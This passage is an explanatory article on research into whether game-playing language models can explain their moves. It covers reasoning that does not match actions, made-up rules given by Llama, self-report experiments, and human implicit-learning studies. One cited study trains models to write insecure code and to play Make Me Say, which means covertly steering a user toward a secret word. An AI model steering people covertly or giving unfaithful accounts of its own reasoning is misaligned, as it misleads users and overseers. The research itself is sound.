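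Without the list of legal moves, the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random player. Much of its improvement therefore depended on help with reading the board.

Other experiments, all on bandits, measured how much the written reasoning helped. After reinforcement learning without reasoning, the small model barely matched the untrained model with it. Raising the limit on each reply from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2-billion-parameter model up to the level of the trained 9-billion one. But when the researchers trained a model to imitate UCB, it matched UCB's results whether or not the examples included reasoning, so a model can learn to play well without learning to explain its play.

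Schmied and colleagues conclude that their training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap on the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and trained the two smaller ones. With ten buttons to choose from, the 2-billion-parameter model tried about 12 percentage points more of them after training. Better results from the small models don't show that they act on their own calculations more often, and the Tic-Tac-Toe experiment didn't ask for a strategy. In any case, the strongest models of 2026 play Tic-Tac-Toe almost perfectly without this training.

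*PaperGuide* (2026) compares the gap with and without training. It ran a three-button version of the test on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to read research papers and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size without that training. When the reasoning was correct, the trained model pressed the right button 50.3% of the time and the other model 41.6%. This is direct evidence that the trained model's actions matched its calculations more closely, though a random press would be right a third of the time. The reasoning was correct in only 16.5% of the trained model's steps and 13.7% of the other model's. Guessing the best of three buttons would be correct more often, so many replies probably contained no usable calculation.

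### Learning from games against itself

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained Qwen2-7B on games against itself. The model played each of six games 1,000 times. For every move in every position, the researchers calculated how often the player who made it went on to win. They first trained the model to imitate moves with a win rate above 0.5, then trained it again to make those moves more likely and the others less likely.

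The table shows win rates before and after training, counting a draw as half a win. The GPT-4 version is from April 2024, and the Nim game has four piles.

| Game | Against random | Against GPT-4 | Against tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 64% → 76% | 45% → 71% | 6% → 10% |
| Connect Four | 62% → 76% | 46% → 63% | 0% → 0% |
| Nim | 44% → 59% | 31% → 37% | 0% → 0% |

After training, the model was much better at beating weak players but still played very poorly against a strong one, the tree search. It scored 10% against the tree search, which means it lost at least 80% of those games. A perfect Tic-Tac-Toe player never loses, so it would score at least 50%.

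The way the researchers scored moves may partly explain this. Suppose a player ignores an open threat, and a weak opponent completes the line only 40% of the time. The player may still win more than half of such games, and the training then treats ignoring the threat as a good move. A stronger training opponent would punish the mistake, but the untrained model won only about 5% of its games against the strongest tree search, so those games contained few good moves to learn from. Of the opponents the researchers tried, the model itself gave the best results.

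Zhang and colleagues recorded only the moves and results. Their training improved play, and nobody knows what it did to the model's advice.

Two chess studies show that this kind of training can change what a model says separately from how it plays. In one example from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a model trained on the best moves considered moving the king to f2 and then activating the rooks, but it played b2 to b3, which its reasoning had not mentioned. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced illegal moves and stopped a model from claiming checkmates that weren't there, but the quality of its moves levelled off.

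### Search around the model and search in writing

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* tests two ways that search can help. The researchers trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on positions that strong game programs had labelled. The positions came from chess, Connect Four and Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. For any position, the model can list the legal moves and estimate each one's chance of winning.

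In external search, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search using the model's estimates and picks the move. In Connect Four, the model also works out the position after each move, with no game program to correct it. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a basic tree search that plays out 100 random games per move is rated 0.

| Simulations per move | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|
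| None | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 428 | 1002 |
| 500 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 499 | not tested |

A player rated D points above an opponent can expect a score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). The Connect Four model without search should therefore score about 64% against the basic tree search. With 1,000 simulations, it should score about 91% against itself without search. A small part of that gain may come from a better way of reading the model's estimates, which added about 50 rating points in chess.

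External search uses the model's knowledge, but the search program makes the final choice. With search, a model could win far more games while giving the same advice as before. The same is true when models write the rules of a game as code and a search program plays from them.

With internal search, the model still chooses the move. The researchers trained it to write out a small tree of moves and replies, carry the values back to the start and then name its move. In one chess position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After searching one step further along its three best lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

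The four-in-a-row models seemed to skip that step when they wrote down replies and then chose a move as if they hadn't. In chess, the same trained model also played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree, so its strength came at least partly from the search it wrote out. Training can apparently teach a model to use its written lookahead when choosing a move. But this model learned only from game data and can't use ordinary language, so nobody can ask it for a strategy and compare the answer with its play.

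### A poker solver that supplies the move

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, by Lin and colleagues, is a rare study that measured both what a model said and how it played, before and after training. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker. In one method, the model imitated about 5,000 examples of expert play. The solver CFR+, which approaches an unexploitable strategy, chose the actions in these examples, and a language model wrote the reasoning. In another method, the model received a reward after each action, based on a solver's evaluation of the options.

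GPT-4.1-mini graded the reasoning from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it used sound poker principles, whether its facts were right and whether the action matched the reasoning. The last column of the table shows the average number of chips won or lost over 100 games against each of four game programs.

| Training | Principles | Facts | Action fits reasoning | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −73.0 |
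| Solver rewards only | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 | −59.3 |
| Imitation, then rewards for winning against itself | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −111.6 |
| Imitation, then solver rewards | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −44.8 |

After imitation and self-play, the model's reasoning sounded much more principled, almost as principled as an expert's, but the model lost more chips than before. When trained with solver rewards alone, it played somewhat better while its reasoning stayed the same.

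Only imitation followed by solver rewards improved both the play and the fit between reasoning and action, but the evidence for the better fit is weak. Lin and colleagues used 20 samples of reasoning per model in their first round of grading, so a rise in the average score from 1.68 to 1.86 amounts to fewer than four points in total. They had also used the same three measures to filter the imitation examples, so the model had learned from text that scored well on them.

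Their final system, ToolPoker, lets the model consult a solver during the game. The model sends a query, receives the recommended action along with figures such as its chance of winning, then writes its reasoning and acts. Training rewards the model for matching the solver's action, using the right format and calling the tool correctly. ToolPoker won an average of 6.9 chips against the four programs in Leduc Hold'em and 45.0 in the larger game of Limit Texas Hold'em, where the untrained model had lost 121.6. It lost only slightly to the solver-based programs, and Lin and colleagues attribute those losses to occasional errors in calling the tool.

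ToolPoker's reasoning also scored close to 2 on all three measures. Its words and actions agree, but both come from the solver's answer. A version that learned only by imitation still gave reasoning that sounded principled, but it played poorly and its play didn't fit the reasoning well, so access to the solver was not enough without training to use it. All these scores come from play with the solver available, so they don't show what the model would advise or how it would play without it.

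## Can a model play well and still describe its play wrongly?

In the previous section, solver rewards made a poker model play somewhat better while its written reasoning stayed the same. Ryd and colleagues looked for a more extreme case in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They trained two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to choose moves without writing any reasoning first, then asked them to explain their moves and the rules. The models' accuracy rose on every task, but their explanations of the two games, chess and one the researchers had invented, did not improve with it.

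### Hot Square Capture

The invented game is Hot Square Capture, which the models can't have read about. It uses a 4 by 4 board, where White has one piece on a1 and Black has one on d4. Players take turns moving one square up, down, left or right. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but may capture only when moving from a "hot" square, one whose column and row numbers add up to an even number:

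```
4  . H . H
3  H . H .
2  . H . H
1  H . H .
   a b c d
```

One piece can stand on any of 16 squares, the other on any of the remaining 15, and either player can be next to move, which makes 16 × 15 × 2 = 480 positions. Ryd and colleagues solved them all with minimax and found that 86% are draws.

The other 14% are easy to find by hand. Exactly one of any two neighbouring squares is hot, and when the players stand next to each other, the one on the hot square wins if it is their turn. There are 24 neighbouring pairs and two players, which makes 48 positions. In 4 more, the player to move is stuck in corner a1 with the opponent on b2, or in d4 with the opponent on c3, and both ways out lead to capture. In another 16, the player to move can set this trap, which leaves 412 draws.

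A complete strategy therefore fits into three rules:

1. Capture if you can.
2. If the opponent is on a1 and you can reach b2, go there. Do the same with d4 and c3.
3. Otherwise, don't step next to an opponent who is on a hot square, and don't enter a1 or d4 if the opponent could then set the trap.

This is shorter than Newell and Simon's list for Tic-Tac-Toe, so the models can't have failed because the right answer was too long.

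A less obvious consequence of the rules is that White can never capture in a game played from the starting position. Both pieces start on hot squares, and every move takes a piece from hot to cold or back, so the two pieces are always on the same kind of square when it is White's turn. Neighbouring squares are always of different kinds, so the pieces are never next to each other on White's turn. A player who had memorised the best move in all 480 positions would play perfectly even without knowing that White can never capture.

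### How the researchers judged the explanations

The other tasks were chess puzzles, sorting four to eight numbers into increasing order, and a lookup puzzle with two tables. For chess, the researchers trained the models to give only the first move of the solution and tested them on the 100 easiest puzzles.

Besides accuracy, they measured two kinds of explanation. After a model answered, they asked it to justify its move and describe what the move changed on the board. In a separate conversation, they asked it for the rules of the task, except in chess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded both kinds of explanation using the correct rules.

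In Hot Square Capture, the models typically made up a justification. One justification was that a move is valid if it lands on an empty square and the square between the two pieces is hot, which is not a rule of the game. In chess, Llama's explanations were only partly readable and referred to pieces by their squares instead of by names such as "knight" or "queen". gpt-oss's explanations became less readable as training went on.

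Both models could usually explain sorting, but that is weak evidence that they could describe what they had learned. Increasing order is the obvious guess, and a model could see the sorted list when justifying its answer. Guessing was also a problem in a version of the lookup puzzle. The model had to find a number for each of two Greek letters, add the numbers and look up the colour for the total, although nobody had told it to add. After training, it often stated the rule correctly, but the researchers later realised that it had guessed addition about as often before training.

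One of the sorting explanations that the post gives as an example of unreliability describes a method that always puts ordinary whole numbers in increasing order. According to this explanation, the model sorted the items by length and then alphabetically. This method puts 7 before 12 because 7 is shorter, and 12 before 95 because 1 comes before 9. A tester who turned the explanation into a program and ran it on these numbers would find no wrong answers.

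### Letting the models reason did not help

Perhaps the models explained their moves badly because they had never practised putting their reasoning into words. Ryd and colleagues therefore trained them on Hot Square Capture again, this time with reinforcement learning, and let them write whatever reasoning they liked before each move.

Llama and gpt-oss both learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or unreadable, and they still couldn't explain their moves. Before training, both said they didn't know the rules. Afterwards, Llama stated false rules, while gpt-oss still said it didn't know them. This surprised the researchers, who had expected coherent reasoning to develop.

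A commenter on the post was less surprised by the result because a model gets no extra reward for writing "I know the rules." The same was true in the Tic-Tac-Toe training of Schmied and colleagues.

However, the examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning can affect whether its reasoning matches its moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compared two kinds of chess training. Models that first learned to predict the single best move played strongest, but reinforcement learning then led them to write reasoning that didn't fit their moves. Models that first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning stayed consistent with their moves, although consistent reasoning can still be an incorrect explanation.

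### Did the models have a rule to report?

The models may have learned the tasks too narrowly to have a rule they could state. Those trained to sort did notably worse when they had to insert a new number into a sorted list. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions, so a model could learn which move goes with which position without representing the idea of a hot square. An honest explanation would then be "this is the move that goes with this position", and the judge would mark it wrong. Ryd and colleagues acknowledge that their view of the correct reasoning inside the model is an assumption. The lookup puzzle is harder to memorise because its tables change every time.

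Training may also have damaged the models' general ability to explain things. After long training on chess, they tended to answer any question about chess with a move. The researchers mixed ordinary instructions into the training to prevent this, which helped only partly, but without those instructions the models completely lost the ability to explain chess moves. One way to check for this damage would be to give the trained model the rules of Hot Square Capture and ask it to explain a move. If it still failed, its failure to state the rules would be weak evidence about what it had learned from playing.

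Some commenters thought that larger or newer models would do better. One objected that the two models were small and not trained to reason. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and was only half a year old. The commenter then found the results more surprising. But both models are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that the strongest models fail in the same way.

### Models that describe themselves correctly

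Other studies have found that models can report things they learned in training without being trained to report them. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The examples never described the models as risk-seeking or risk-averse, but the models could later say which they were.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. One model learned to make risky choices, another to write insecure code, and a third to play Make Me Say. In this game, the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first or revealing this aim. The researchers then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety, or which of ten words it wanted the user to say.

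With a very small change to a single layer, models described their training correctly in 100% of answers for risk and 85% for insecure code. For Make Me Say, the figure was 66% when the secret word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". The Make Me Say questions covered the word the model was aiming for, but not how it steered a conversation towards that word, which would be closer to explaining its play.

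Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more detail. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary customers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each customer had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each feature of the options, and always chose the option with the higher weighted total. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height +80 and floor area −40, and two condos differ only in these features:

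| | Ceiling height (0 to 1) | Floor area (0 to 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condo A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 72 − 20 = 52 |
| Condo B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 16 − 4 = 12 |

The models saw 50 choices per customer, such as "Macbeth chooses condo A", but never the weights behind them. The researchers then estimated from new choices which weights each model was using, and asked it in separate conversations to report them.

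| Correlation between reported weights and those in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models couldn't look back at their own choices, and common sense couldn't have produced these results because the weights were random. The further training also helped with customers for whom the models had learned no special weights, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

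### Reporting a tendency and reporting a procedure

A tendency such as "prefers risk" takes only a word or two to state and stays the same from one choice to the next. A procedure for playing Hot Square Capture has to match different moves to different features of the board, and a player has to identify those features to explain it. So a model might correctly report that it attacks more than it defends and still be unable to explain a particular attack.

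The weights in the condo experiment lie somewhere in between. Anyone who knows that Macbeth adds up weighted features needs only the five weights to reproduce every choice. But the question named the five features and asked how heavily the model weighted each, so the models only had to fill in numbers. In Hot Square Capture, they had to come up with the idea of a hot square themselves. The results could differ partly because of how the questions were asked, rather than because of what the models had learned.

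Bozoukov and colleagues offer some evidence that a tendency a model reports can be very simple inside the model. When they replaced the training with a single fixed list of numbers, added to the model's hidden state for every prompt, the self-descriptions were about as accurate as before. The same addition could push a model both to make risky choices and to use the word "risk" when asked about itself, which would make the description accurate without the model having examined its own choices. The addition may still contain a procedure, since the rest of the model can respond to it differently in different situations.

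Plunkett and colleagues do not rule out the same possibility for the weights their models reported. The models may have learned to report the weights as a result of learning to choose by them, without introspecting.

A commenter on the Hot Square Capture post proposed a related explanation. Training on risky choices fits a familiar kind of character, someone who likes risk, and a model that takes on this character will also describe itself as liking risk. No familiar character knows the rules of a game nobody has heard of, so a model may learn the moves as a habit without learning to describe them. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it.

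Predicting a move is also different from explaining it. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model could do this by working out its answer and reporting part of it. A model could predict its next move in Hot Square Capture in the same way and be no better at explaining why it chose that move.

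### People who controlled a factory they could not explain

Psychologists found a similar mismatch in people. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) asked participants to manage a simulated sugar factory. On every turn, participants chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory produced. They tried to reach a target output and stay there. In a second task based on the same equation, participants tried to make a "computer person" very friendly by choosing how friendly to be themselves.

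Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation for the factory:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output

Output is in thousands of tons, workers are in hundreds, and both run from 1 to 12. On about two thirds of turns, the program also moves the output one step up or down. Without that extra step, if the last output was 6 and the manager employs 7, the next output is 8. If the manager then keeps the workforce at 7, output falls back to 6. To reach a target of 9, the manager should set the number of workers halfway between the last output and the target, a rule that is easy to follow but hard to discover.

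The review *Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reports that practice made people better at controlling both tasks but no better at answering written questions about them. The questions required them to predict the next output from earlier values. Teaching people the principles helped them answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control. When asked how they controlled the system, many said they couldn't put it into words.

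People who controlled the system better also tended to do worse on the questions, though this finding is weaker. Buchner and colleagues report that 9 of the 10 correlations in the original study were negative, but only one of them, and the average of all ten, differed reliably from zero. They suggest that a good manager keeps the factory near its target and so sees fewer of the situations covered by the questions than a bad manager does.

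The first experiment tested this with 38 students. In its second half, students who saw more different situations tended to spend fewer turns on target (a correlation of −0.40) and answer more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between turns on target and correct answers was only −0.10, which could easily be chance. In a second experiment, changing the target made people see more situations, but they answered fewer questions correctly. The range of situations people see therefore can't be the whole explanation.

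Dienes and Berry describe further evidence that people begin by learning what to do in particular situations, as if filling in a table. In one later study, people did better on questions about situations they had met than on made-up ones. When shown a situation they had previously handled correctly, they gave the same response 57% of the time. Someone who learns this way has learned something useful but has no general rule to state. The same may be true of the models in Hot Square Capture.

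People's goals also affect whether they can state the rule they have learned. In *The effects of learning goals on implicit and explicit learning*, Geddes (1997) used the computer person and told some participants to look for the pattern behind its behaviour instead of aiming for a target. Those participants could state the rule afterwards. The training of Llama and gpt-oss was more like aiming for a target, since it rewarded or demonstrated good moves and never required the models to state a rule.

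### How far the comparison goes

The human studies show that people can improve at a task without getting better at explaining it. So a model's false account of Hot Square Capture is no reason to dismiss its good moves as luck. A player who can't answer one kind of question may also be able to explain something when asked another way. Before concluding that a model doesn't know the capture rule, a tester could ask it whether White on b1 may capture Black on b2 (it may not, because b1 is cold) and ask about positions from its own games.

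The comparison does not show that models and people learn in the same way, or that a model has unconscious knowledge. Psychologists disagree about whether even the human results involve it. Some of their tests depend on how confident people are in their answers, and the experiments with Llama and gpt-oss did not measure confidence. The people were also far from perfect, and were on target in only about 9 of the last 30 turns in the first experiment by Buchner and colleagues.

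The two models' explanations also failed in different ways. The response from gpt-oss was that it didn't know the rules. This is an admission of a gap, like a person saying they can't put something into words. Llama's response contained made-up rules, which is worse for anyone who relies on the explanation.

A later study of the sugar factory and the computer person tested people's explanations in a way that would also work for models. Dienes and Berry report that Stanley and colleagues (1989) had people write instructions after every ten turns, then gave those instructions to newcomers. The instructions helped only when people wrote them about 40 turns after their own play improved, so their explanations did eventually catch up with their play. A commenter on the Hot Square Capture post suggested something similar for models, in which a model trained on a task writes a prompt that teaches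 an untrained copy to do it. Ryd liked the idea but warned that it might be hard to get started if the model can't explain anything at first.
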